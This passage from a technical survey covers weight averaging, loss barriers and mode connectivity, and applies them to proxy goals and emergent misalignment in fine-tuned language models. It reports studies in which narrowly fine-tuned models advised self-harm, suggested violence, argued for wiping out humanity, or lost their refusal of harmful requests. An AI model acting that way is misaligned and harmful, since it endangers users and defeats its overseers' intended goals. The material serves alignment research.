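For larger numbers of features, the researchers derive an approximate formula in which accuracy rises with a score. If a classifier has n_v invariant and n_s spurious features, its score is

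((1 − p)·n_s + n_v) / √n_s

Their formulas for two classifiers also cover the extreme cases. The table gives the results for two classifiers that each have 5 invariant and 20 spurious features, at p = 0.9. A single classifier scores 1.57.

| What the two classifiers share | Ensemble score | Weight-average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Invariant features only | 2.21 | 3.79 |
| Everything | 1.57 | 1.57 |
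| Spurious features only | 1.57 | 1.01 |

If the classifiers share all their features, averaging changes nothing. If they share only the spurious ones, the weight average does worse than either classifier, because it keeps the spurious features at full strength and weakens the invariant ones.

Lin and colleagues expect real models to share more of their invariant features than of their spurious ones, because there are few invariant features and many spurious ones. They call this a conjecture, and their evidence for it is indirect. Averaging CLIP's weights before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet beat the ensemble on shifted versions of ImageNet, where both models should have learned relevant invariant features. It did not beat the ensemble on scenes, cars, textures and food, where fine-tuning on ImageNet should have taught few such features. The reasoning behind the conjecture reverses for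 a narrow dataset with one coherent proxy, because separate runs are likely to share the only spurious feature there is to learn.

Interpolation with the starting model looks better in this theory, provided that the starting model lacks the proxy. Both models share the features that support the intended goal and survive fine-tuning, so these features keep their full effect for any α. A proxy that only the fine-tuned model learned keeps α² of its effect, or a quarter at α = 0.5. If the proxy had twice the effect of the intended goal in the fine-tuned model, the averaged model would choose the intended action for any α below about 0.71.

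Real networks should fall somewhat short of this. Near the pretrained weights, part of the change in a network's output is linear in the weight changes, and part comes from the product of changes in different layers. Interpolation multiplies the linear part by α and the product part by α², so at α = 0.5 a proxy might keep between a quarter and half of its effect, depending on how fine-tuning produced it. The calculation also assumes that fine-tuning left the intended features in place, which may be false if it overwrote an old disposition.

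### Weak partners and overconfident partners

The theory also describes when an average should do worse than the better of its two members. Lin and colleagues average a classifier that has 5 invariant and 20 spurious features with a range of second classifiers. Averaging helps in most cases, but not when the second classifier has learned no invariant features. If it has 20 spurious features of its own and no invariant ones, averaging lowers the score from 1.57 to 1.42. If it has one invariant feature, the average scores 1.58, just enough to make averaging worthwhile.

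For goals, the better of the two models being averaged is usually the aligned one. If narrow fine-tuning has left the other model with nothing that tracks the intended goal, the theory predicts that the average will pursue that goal less well than the aligned model does. People would want the average for its new skill despite this loss.

Averaging can also help less when one model is much more confident than the other. A model is overconfident if it gives its answers higher probabilities than its accuracy justifies. Multiplying all the scores by five leaves the chosen answer unchanged but raises the model's confidence. With scores of (2, 1, 1), for example, the top answer's probability rises from 0.576 to 0.99. When one of the two classifiers in the six-feature model has scores more than five times as large as they should be, it decides nearly every case, and the other mostly breaks its ties.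 At p = 0.9, this lowers the accuracy of the weight average from 0.973 to about 0.935, which is still better than the 0.865 of a single classifier.

Fine-tuned CLIP was overconfident on natural photographs that an older network had misclassified. It was right 37% of the time, but its average confidence was above 70%. On images where the pretrained model was right and the fine-tuned model was wrong, the fine-tuned model's error was often large enough to make their average wrong too.

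As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose balanced averaging (BANG), which changes the fine-tuning and then averages as before. The fine-tuning uses label smoothing and Mixup. Label smoothing sets the target for the right class at, say, 0.8 instead of 1 and divides the rest among the other classes. Mixup trains on blends of two images with blended labels. With both, the averaged model scored 64.9% on the five shifted sets, compared with 63.0% for plain WiSE-FT, and ImageNet accuracy barely changed. The averaged model corrected the fine-tuned model's mistakes on 13.4% of images, up from 10.6%.

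Label smoothing and Mixup also improve the fine-tuned model itself, so the researchers tested whether confidence was the cause. They kept the ordinary fine-tuned model and reduced its share of the whole network, which is the same as lowering α. This gave 64.1%, while reducing its share of only the last layer gave no improvement. The 64.1% is a little optimistic because the researchers picked the best value of α separately for each shifted set. The result still suggests that part of the benefit of a small α comes from offsetting overconfidence.

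The same concern applies to a fine-tuned language model that is highly confident in a proxy. Suppose the aligned model scores the intended action one point above the proxy action, and the fine-tuned model scores the proxy action three points above the intended one. Averaging their scores then favors the intended action only if α is below 0.25, whereas the cut-off would be 0.5 if the models were equally confident. Softer training targets might raise the cut-off by making the model less confident in the proxy, but they wouldn't teach it to distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, because every training example still fits both.

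### Tests with language models

The animal example suggests that an ensemble should do better if its members rely on different features. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, compared ordinary ensembles of language models, whose members differ only by chance, with ensembles trained to be diverse, and measured how well each predicted text unlike the training data. Penalising members for producing similar outputs made no significant difference, nor did giving extra weight to wrong predictions or to very confident ones. Training members to represent the similarities between examples differently gave a substantial gain in image classification, but Yunis could not find a version of this method that beat ordinary ensembles of language models.

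The methods may have failed to make the language models learn different features, or chance differences between training runs may already provide most of the useful variety. Either way, the experiment measured how well ensembles predict text, which gives little evidence about whether separate fine-tuned models pursue the same proxy.

Training data can also expose a model to a variety of spurious features. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning two models that handle both images and text, Llama-3.2-11B-vision-instruct and Qwen2.5-vl-7b-instruct, on examples of misleading cues. The more kinds of cue the data contained, the better the models did on kinds they had not seen, but the worse they did on ordinary images. This remedy differs from averaging because the examples themselves separate the cue from the right answer. With a single proxy goal, such examples would supply the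 information that every run lacked.

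## Can models that learned different strategies be averaged?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the averaged weights give a working model, and the geometric explanation concerns when they do. Two models can each perform well while the loss rises on the straight line between their weights. An average that falls where the loss is high performs badly, whatever features the two models have. In two older sets of experiments, one on text and one on images, such a rise accompanied a difference in how the models solved the task.

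### Loss barriers

For two models A and B trained on the same task, let θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ_A + α·θ_B, so that α is model B's share of the average. The barrier height between them is the largest value, over all α from 0 to 1, of

loss(θ(α)) − [(1 − α)·loss(θ_A) + α·loss(θ_B)]

The part in brackets is what the loss would be if it changed steadily from one model to the other. If both models have a loss of 0.4 and their equal average has a loss of 1.1, the barrier height is at least 0.7. If the barrier height is close to zero, the models are linearly connected.

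A network with two weights, u and v, shows how a barrier can arise. Its output is u·v·x, and the correct output is x. The weights (1, 1) solve the task, and so do (−1, −1), because the minus signs cancel. Their average is (0, 0), which outputs 0 for every input. Averaging can break combinations of weights that worked in both models. The two models here are too far apart for the locality term in the variance formula to be negligible.

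These two networks compute the same function, so a barrier doesn't always mean that two models learned different things. Large networks have many such symmetries, which are changes to the weights that don't affect the output. The best known is permutation, which swaps neurons along with their connections.

According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), linear connectivity typically requires that the models share the early part of their training, or that a permutation lines up the two models' neurons. *Model Merging* (2026) describes a standard test by Frankle and colleagues, who trained two copies of a network from the same initial weights with different random data orders and measured the loss barrier between them. Image classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained model are usually linearly connected. For example, *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports low loss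 on the straight lines between CLIP models, each fine-tuned on a different tiny training set. On two of the image collections, the lowest test loss on the line was about 0.07 and 0.12 below that of the better endpoint.

### Two groups of BERT classifiers

Text classifiers gave a different result. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied 100 copies of BERT, an early language model that is very small by today's standards. Other researchers had fine-tuned the copies on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first. For example, "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not. The copies had the same pretrained weights and settings, and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training examples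 and the initial weights of the final layer.

A model can do well on MNLI by checking whether the two sentences share their words, but shortcuts like this fail on pairs in the HANS diagnostic set. Juneja and colleagues took the five best and five worst models on the word-overlap part of HANS and interpolated between the weights of pairs of them. The loss on ordinary MNLI examples stayed low between two of the best models and between two of the worst, but rose between one of the best and one of the worst.

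They then compared all the models using the convexity gap, the largest barrier height on any stretch of the line between two models. The gap can be positive even when the barrier height between the endpoints is zero. For example, if the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, the barrier height between the endpoints is zero, but the convexity gap is 0.2 because the loss rises between the second and fourth points. A clustering algorithm used these gaps to sort the models into two groups.

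| Test | Syntax group, 88 models (%) | Word-overlap group, 12 models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI examples | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| HANS pairs that share words but don't follow | 30.1 | 9.6 |

The groups performed almost equally well on the task they trained for but very differently on HANS, though the researchers used no HANS examples to form them. Gaps in the training loss also predicted HANS accuracy. This could help detect proxy goals, because developers may not know in advance which unfamiliar situations would reveal a proxy.

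The larger group had not learned the right rule either, since it still failed on about 70% of these HANS pairs. Its models are sensitive to grammar but tend to use another shortcut, accepting any grammatical unit of the first sentence as true. A model using this shortcut would wrongly infer "the dog barked" from "if the dog barked, the cat ran". Models in the word-overlap group tended to do better on such pairs, probably because they had not learned the grammar that the shortcut requires.

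The researchers repeated the experiment on two other tasks. Models trained to recognise duplicate questions also fell into two groups, but the groups' scores on the diagnostic set differed by only about one point. Of 48 models trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, only one was separated from the others by substantial barriers, and it handled unfamiliar sentences better than any of them. So a model separated from the rest doesn't necessarily have a worse strategy.

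More training on the same data didn't reliably move models out of the worse group. Among the duplicate-question models, those near the boundary sometimes moved into the larger group, while those near a group's centre became more firmly part of that group.

The grouping depended on pretraining and on the fine-tuning procedure. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned versions did better on HANS and showed no clear groups, although the barriers between them were about as high as BERT's. For BERT, training the final layer alone before training the whole network shrank the barriers and largely removed the groups.

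### Averaging within a group and across groups

When Juneja and colleagues interpolated between two models that relied on word overlap, the loss on HANS fell markedly towards the midpoint, but accuracy did not rise consistently. Loss depends on how confident a model is, so it can fall when a model becomes less sure of the same wrong answer.

This fits the rule that averaging can't correct a shared error when there are only two answers, which on HANS are "follows" and "does not follow". MNLI models have three labels, but two of them count as "does not follow", and the rule still holds. Averaging two fine-tuned models that pursue the same proxy goal might likewise reduce a measured loss without changing the averaged model's top-rated action. A system that samples its actions would choose the proxy action somewhat less often.

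Averaging a word-overlap model with a syntax model could produce a model on the barrier between them, where accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples fell. Juneja and colleagues suggest that this may explain why weight averaging had helped text classifiers less than image classifiers in earlier work. They could join the two kinds of model by a curved path along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant, but the HANS loss peaked partway along it. The region of low MNLI loss therefore contains many models that rely on shortcuts, and staying inside it doesn't ensure that a model keeps its strategy.

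### A planted cue in images

With BERT, the researchers had to infer each model's strategy from its mistakes. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) controlled the strategies by adding a small box to photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. The position of the box indicated the class. Networks learn easy cues first, so an image classifier called ResNet-18 relied on the box when trained on these photographs. They trained other copies on photographs without boxes.

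To compare the models, the researchers changed one property of the images at a time, such as moving the box at random or replacing the photograph while keeping the box. They count two models as mechanistically similar if the same set of changes leaves their loss unaffected. Models trained without the box performed equally well wherever it appeared, while models that relied on it did much worse when it moved.

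No straight low-loss path connected the two kinds of model, even after the researchers permuted the neurons of one network to match the other. A quadratic low-loss path, which bends towards one extra set of trained weights, did connect them. But accuracy on the altered images was not maintained along the curve, so the models on it did not all use the same mechanism.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two low-loss models are not linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries, they must use different mechanisms. They show this for a small network on simplified data and support it with experiments on larger networks.

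### Fine-tuning without the cue

They then tested whether fine-tuning on clean images would remove the reliance on the box. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned model usually stayed linearly connected to its starting model on images with boxes, and responded to the altered images in much the same way. The table shows ResNet-18 models that were first trained on images of which 60% had the box, then fine-tuned on 2,500 images without it.

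| Test images | Small learning rate (%) | Medium learning rate (%) | CBFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8 | 75.7 | 74.1 |
| Box in the position for the right class | 98.7 | 98.4 | 71.5 |
| Box in a random position | 17.5 | 23.6 | 73.4 |
| Box kept, photograph replaced | 90.1 | 83.4 | 8.8 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, a model correctly classified about 76% of images without a box, but a misplaced box still cut its accuracy to 17.5%. When the box indicated a different class from the one in the photograph, the model gave the box's class in 90% of cases. Testing only on images without a box would not have revealed that the model still relied on the box.

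The last column shows connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), a method the researchers designed. It raises the loss on the line back to the starting model, which is roughly the opposite of penalizing a model for moving away from its start. It also trains the network to represent images similarly whether or not they contain the box. The resulting models largely ignored the box. CBFT needs both kinds of image, so users must already know which cue they want to remove.

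Ordinary fine-tuning did change the mechanism in two cases, and loss barriers appeared in both. In the first, the learning rate was large, which probably also damages useful features from the earlier training. In the second, the starting model had seen the right box in every image. It had learned to ignore the photographs, so it had nothing to reuse on clean images and had to learn a new mechanism.

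Training on the clean images neither encouraged nor discouraged use of the box, just as training on contract summaries neither rewards nor penalises refusing harmful requests. If language models behave in the same way, a disposition that the narrow data never touch could survive gentle fine-tuning. That would help an aligned model keep its goals, but it would also preserve any proxy goal the starting model already had. The clean images contained no new shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the narrow data themselves favour a proxy.

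### From strategies to goals

If there is a barrier between an aligned model and its narrowly fine-tuned version, the conjecture implies that their mechanisms differ. Because the fine-tuned model began from the aligned model's weights, an accidental difference such as permuted neurons is a less likely explanation than it would be for models trained separately. But a model's mechanism can change without changing its goals, for example if it learns a new way to find the important clause in a contract. A barrier is therefore a reason to test the fine-tuned model's goals, though it doesn't show whether a proxy has replaced the intended goal.

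A barrier also rules out averaging as an easy remedy. The models in the middle of the line have a high loss, so they might fail to follow the proxy only because they do nothing well. A small α could avoid the barrier, but it would lose most of the new skill.

We can conclude much less if there is no barrier, as a simple linear model shows. Its output is w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, where x₁ measures how well an action serves the customer and x₂ measures how fast it closes the case. In the training data x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and the right output is x₁. The weights (1, 0) represent the intended goal and (0, 1) the proxy. Interpolating between them gives (1 − α, α), which has zero training error for every α from 0 to 1 because the weights sum to 1. But for an action with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which serves the customer slowly, the output is 1 − α, so it falls from 1 to 0 as α increases.

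Lubana and colleagues note this exception themselves, and they expect different mechanisms to be linearly connected only if they are similarly complex. Two goals that a language model can state in equally short sentences might meet this condition, but we can't infer the complexity of an internal mechanism from the sentence that describes it.

Some connected models in the experiments also behave differently. Within the syntax group of BERT models, the standard deviation of accuracy on the HANS word-overlap pairs was 11 points. In the WiSE-FT experiment, ImageNet accuracy did not dip between the weights of the original and the fine-tuned CLIP, although fine-tuning had made CLIP worse on paintings and other renditions.

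Averaging is therefore most useful when the goal has changed but the line is flat, and a connectivity test can't detect that the goal has changed. In this case, interpolation can gradually shift the model back towards the intended goal while it keeps working, as in the linear example.

### Large language models and low-rank adapters

Barriers also occur between fine-tuned large language models. In BERT, barriers separated models that had learned different strategies, but recent experiments don't show this for large language models.

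Most of this evidence concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains an adapter made of two much smaller matrices, A and B, so that the new weights are W₀ + BA. In *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference*, Dold, Sommer and colleagues (2026) trained separate adapters for the language model Qwen2.5-7B on several question-answering tasks. Along the straight lines between adapters, the training loss rose to a distinct peak halfway. Curved paths reduced or avoided the peaks.

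This looks like the BERT result, but Dold and colleagues interpolated A and B separately, which is different from averaging the models' weights. Halfway between two adapters, their method adds

¼·(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

to the original weights, whereas a weight average adds ½·(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). The cross terms combine matrices that never trained together. If they contribute little, the midpoint carries only half as much of the learned change as a true weight average. Flipping the signs of both A and B also leaves the product BA unchanged, as with u and v in the two-weight network. Some of the measured barrier may come from this, and the researchers did not compare the adapters' strategies.

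Kozodoi and colleagues measured barriers between their Qwen 3.5 adapters for different domains. The barriers grew steadily with training but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the optimal number of steps. The researchers suggest that the low-rank constraint keeps the adapters within the pretrained model's low-loss region. Still, if the loss is the usual log-loss, a barrier of 0.35 reduces the probability of the correct next token by about 30% in geometric mean. Plain averaging had also lost much of its accuracy by that point, so a moderate barrier doesn't guarantee a good average. The adapters were trained on different data, so the barriers are weak evidence about models that learned different strategies for one task.

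Language models with different styles can apparently be interpolated. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues that interpolating between a model's Instruct version, built for direct answers, and its Thinking version, built for longer reasoning, gives well-behaved models because no significant barrier lies between them. This is further evidence that the lack of a barrier between two models doesn't prove they work the same way.

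Work on symmetries also makes it less clear what a barrier means. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) argues that Transformers, the architecture behind BERT and current language models, have more kinds of symmetry than permutation, and that accounting for them can reduce or even remove barriers. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports aligning independently trained language models of up to a billion parameters well enough to interpolate between them. Juneja and colleagues looked for permutations that would align their BERT models and found that none were needed, but they may have missed other symmetries. If so, the barrier might reflect the arrangement of the weights more than the strategy, though the groups would still predict HANS accuracy.

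Moving along a line between models can also leave one measure almost unchanged while another drops sharply. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful examples for only ten steps and then moved its weights in the direction of that change. The model's safety on harmful requests collapsed quickly, while its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact. A developer who checked only task performance along this line would have missed the collapse. The safety score measures a disposition to refuse, not a goal, but the same lesson applies to goals.

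The sharpest contrast with BERT, which needed only a new random seed to learn a different strategy, comes from emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping to find a solution that fitted the data equally well with less misconduct elsewhere. They found no meaningful alternative. They did not measure connectivity, and they note that the runs may have reached either one solution or several that all produce broad misalignment.

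*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models trained on data of this kind can learn only the narrow bad behaviour, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. These two solutions resemble BERT's two groups more closely than adapters trained on different domains do. Measuring the barrier between them and testing how their average behaves outside the training topic would show whether different strategies in a large language model block averaging or blend.

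## Do separate narrow fine-tunes go wrong in the same way?

The variance and feature-diversity accounts both imply that averaging several fine-tuned models can remove an error only if the models make different errors. Researchers can check whether language models do, because several groups have fine-tuned copies of one starting model on different narrow datasets and recorded how the copies misbehave elsewhere. Most of that work concerns emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

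### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident. They fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

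Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on secure code, and on insecure code that the data framed as educational. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither produced the effect, and that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The educational examples also contained insecure code, so training on insecure code was not enough by itself to make a model broadly malicious. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about why the assistant wrote the code.

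Most later studies copy the original test. They ask the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and sample many answers. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. The misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers (those scoring above 50 for coherence) that score below 30 for alignment.

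These rates vary widely. *Position* (2026) cites a rate of 4.01% from later work with insecure code. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight newer open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights) on 13 datasets. On the eight questions, the average rate was 0.00 after fine-tuning on insecure code and 0.18 after fine-tuning on incorrect financial advice.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance. In each domain, they fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Every wrong dataset produced broad misalignment, and no correct one did. When they started from a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, it became misaligned to a similar degree, so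 the damage can't consist only of lost refusal training.

The misalignment rate measures a disposition to give malicious answers, not a goal, and it partly reflects tone. Some of the fine-tuned models in this study gave satirical or absurd answers, which suggests they were imitating a kind of character.

### A shared direction

A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute while it processes a text. We can treat the activations at one layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a change in them has a direction. Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for the direction that separates a model's misaligned answers from its aligned ones. They did this for models fine-tuned on different bad datasets and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment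 Is Not Magical* that most of the similarities were above 0.8. Two random directions in a space this large would almost always have a similarity close to 0.

Soligo and colleagues also removed the direction from the activations while a model was answering. Removing a direction taken from one model reduced misaligned answers in models fine-tuned on other datasets. This is better evidence than the similarity alone, because two models could share a direction that did not affect their behaviour.

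Wang and colleagues reached a similar result with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, which researchers interpret by reading the texts that activate each one most. From 2.1 million features, the team picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They added each one to GPT-4o's activations to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted the strongest ones from the misaligned models. Ten features had the clearest effects both when added and when subtracted.

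The strongest of the ten activates mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. It separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment across the fine-tuned models. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many kinds of character, some of them malicious, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones because they would be likely to give such answers.

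If this is right, each fine-tuning run strengthens the same characters, and averaging the runs would leave them strong.

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, offer weaker support. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on racially stereotyped remarks about photographs of faces, and ten directions accounted for 60–70% of the variation in its activations during misaligned answers. That suggests there are few ways for the model to go wrong. But they analysed the fine-tuned model's activations, not how they had changed from the starting model's, so some of this concentration may have existed before fine-tuning.

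### Why training favours the broad solution

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues had to add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalty to train a model that misbehaves only in the domain it was fine-tuned on. The penalty raises the loss when the model's output probabilities on prompts outside that domain move away from those of the starting model.

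Without the penalty, training leads to the broad solution because it is more efficient and stable than the narrow one. For a weight change of the same size, the broad solution lowers the training loss more, and its loss rises less when the researchers perturb the weights slightly. Both properties should make it easier to reach from almost any random seed.

To look for a less harmful solution, Zhang and colleagues used learning-rate schedules that decayed smoothly, restarted partway, or rose and fell in cycles. They then looked for pairs of runs where the run with lower training loss also had the better alignment score.

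On the 24 original questions (the eight questions in three formats), the largest gap of this kind was 16 to 17 points out of 100. It shrank to about 4 points on 200 general questions and about 2 on 320 questions about harmful topics, so the larger gap was probably noise from having few questions. How misaligned a run became depended mostly on its training loss. On the 320 questions, runs with lower loss tended to have worse alignment scores, with a correlation of 0.84 between loss and score.

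This is fairly good evidence that schedules alone don't lead to a better solution, at least for one model and one dataset. It is weaker evidence about whether the runs fail on the same questions. Two runs could have the same average score but fail on different questions, in which case averaging could still help.

### Is the shared error just the pretrained model returning?

One possible source of shared errors is the pretrained model. Fine-tuning might weaken the later training in how to behave, so that the pretrained model's behaviour comes back. All the fine-tunes would then fail where the pretrained model fails.

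Zhang and colleagues compared the harmlessness scores of pretrained and misaligned models question by question. The average correlation was 0.30, both on 1,414 general user questions and on 320 questions about harmful topics. That accounts for about 9% of the variation between questions, so the pretrained model seems to explain a small part of the pattern.

The effect of fine-tuning on insecure code varied by question. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, the pretrained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 68 and the aligned version scored 99. The fine-tuned model still scored 94, so it had mostly kept its alignment training on that question. On a version of the quick-money question formatted as a code template, the pretrained model scored 96 and the aligned one almost 100, but the fine-tuned model scored 74, worse than both.

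These results are consistent with the idea that fine-tuning strengthens parts of what the starting model already contains, and that the data determine which parts. Simple regressions on the prompt's activations before fine-tuning also usually explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning.

### Averaging two misaligned models

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, directly tested what averaging does to a shared error. For each of two starting models, they used two low-rank adapters that others had released, one fine-tuned on bad medical advice and one on risky financial advice, both of which cause broad misalignment. They averaged the two adapters' weight changes in various proportions and compared the merged model's misalignment rate with the weighted mean of its parents' rates. For comparison, they also mixed a misaligned adapter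 with a benign one scaled to the same size.

The table gives the share of broad misalignment that survived.

| Partner's share of the mixture (%) | Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner (%) | Qwen2.5-14B, benign partner (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, benign partner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89 | 78 | 92 | 77 |
| 25 | 84 | 51 | 86 | 30 |
| 40 | 96 | 10 | 83 | 5 |
| 50 | 95 | 1 | 92 | 1 |

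Merging two misaligned models kept nearly all of their misalignment, but this alone doesn't show that their fine-tunes pushed the model's answers the same way. If merging simply averaged the parents' answer probabilities, the merged model's misalignment rate would be the mean of theirs even if they failed on entirely different questions. An equal merge with a benign model would then keep half of the misalignment, but it kept about 1%. A misaligned change at half strength therefore evidently has almost no effect on its own. Two such changes together had nearly the full effect, so they must have pushed the model's answers the same way.

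The two adapters might still work through different internal mechanisms whose effects on the answers add up. The error remains after averaging either way.

Averaging can work well when the other model lacks the error. In one further test, Zhou and Rodolà left the benign partner at its natural size, and a 10% share of an adapter for a retrieval task removed the misalignment completely. But mixing in a benign adapter usually removed the broad misalignment before the narrow bad advice. With a 40% benign share, the medical adapter for Qwen2.5-14B kept 10% of its broad misalignment and 37% of its bad medical answers, so a developer who asked only general questions would have thought the model safer than it was.

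The experiment tested only one pair of misaligned adapters per starting model, used a language model to judge the answers, and did not average fully fine-tuned weights. It is still the closest match to what the variance account describes, and averaging removed no more than 17% of the broad misalignment at any mixing proportion. Separate runs on the same dataset should agree at least as much as runs on two different ones.

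If fine-tunes share their error, a developer gains little by training more of them to average. The obvious model to average with is the starting model, which scored zero on both kinds of misalignment in these tests. Interpolating between it and a fine-tune doesn't require the fine-tuning runs to differ from each other.

### Where fine-tunes differ

Li and colleagues dispute that misaligned models generally share a direction. They extracted directions from models fine-tuned on data in other formats, including insecure code, a medical dataset rewritten as code, and a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences. The directions from datasets of ordinary advice or chat were very similar to one another but not to those from datasets in code format.

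The cosine similarity gives a rough idea of how much of each fine-tune's activation shift would remain after averaging. Suppose the fine-tunes all shift the activations by equal amounts, and averaging their weights also averages these shifts. If M models all have cosine similarity c with one another, the average keeps (1 + (M − 1)c)/M of each model's shift along its own direction, which never falls below c. With c = 0.8, the average keeps 0.90 for two models and 0.82 for ten.

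| Datasets | Starting model | Cosine similarity | Shift kept by an equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, aesthetic preferences | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Medical advice, financial advice | Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice, the same data as code | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Financial advice, insecure code | Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Medical advice, insecure code | Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.04 | 0.48 |

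The last column is an estimate. The adapter experiments suggest that misalignment drops steeply once a model keeps less than about three quarters of the change from fine-tuning. If the same holds for these models, averaging a medical-advice model with an insecure-code model would remove most of the broad misalignment, but averaging it with a financial-advice model would remove very little. Zhou and Rodolà's results match the prediction for the financial-advice model, but they did not test the other prediction because they did not merge an insecure-code model.

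Li and colleagues also tried to realign one fine-tuned model by removing the misalignment direction found in another. Olmo-3.1-32B fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction cut this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. This result seriously undermines the claim that misalignment has a single direction, but it does not contradict the finding that advice datasets share one.

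Format seems to matter more than subject. Putting the same content in code format instead of advice format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned model behaves worse on prompts that resemble its training data, with resemblance measured from the starting model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harm in the answers was −0.73. A language model scored the harm, and its ratings correlated only moderately with a human's, at about 0.60, but the pattern appeared in every combination.

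Two fine-tunes on different data should therefore fail on somewhat different prompts, and averaging them might help. But a developer with one narrow task usually has one dataset. When two fine-tunes share a dataset, each prompt is equally far from the training data of both, so this finding gives no reason to expect them to fail differently.

Domingues and colleagues found further differences by scoring eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and discrimination. Among their 104 fine-tunes, 1,317 pairs had identical rates on the eight standard questions. Within these pairs, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change. Repeated sampling of the test items alone gave a difference of only 0.07. Fine-tuning on insecure code scored 0.00 on the standard questions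 but still raised discrimination by 0.18.

Much of this variety is irrelevant to weight averaging, because many of the pairs come from different starting models. The total change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, two models whose weights cannot simply be averaged. The results for deception are relevant to averaging fine-tunes from the same starting model. Deception rose in all eight models, and it rose more than any other behaviour for nine of the 13 datasets. Averaging fine-tunes from several datasets might therefore weaken discrimination or sycophancy, where only some of the fine-tunes had acquired it, but leave much of the deception.

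Wang and colleagues also found both shared and distinct errors. Their insecure-code models more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, whereas the models trained on wrong advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. The toxic persona feature was active in both kinds of model.

There is less evidence about random seeds. Domingues and colleagues trained one seed for each combination, and Zhang and colleagues compared average scores across schedules. Wang and colleagues used three seeds per dataset and found broad misalignment from every wrong dataset, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on a particular seed. None of these comparisons shows how often two seeds fail on the same question, which is what the covariance term in the variance account measures.

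Separate fine-tunes may also look more alike than they are because most studies test them with the same few questions and similar judges. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied, and that it may partly reflect quirks of the datasets and the choice of evaluation.

### Bad examples and ambiguous ones

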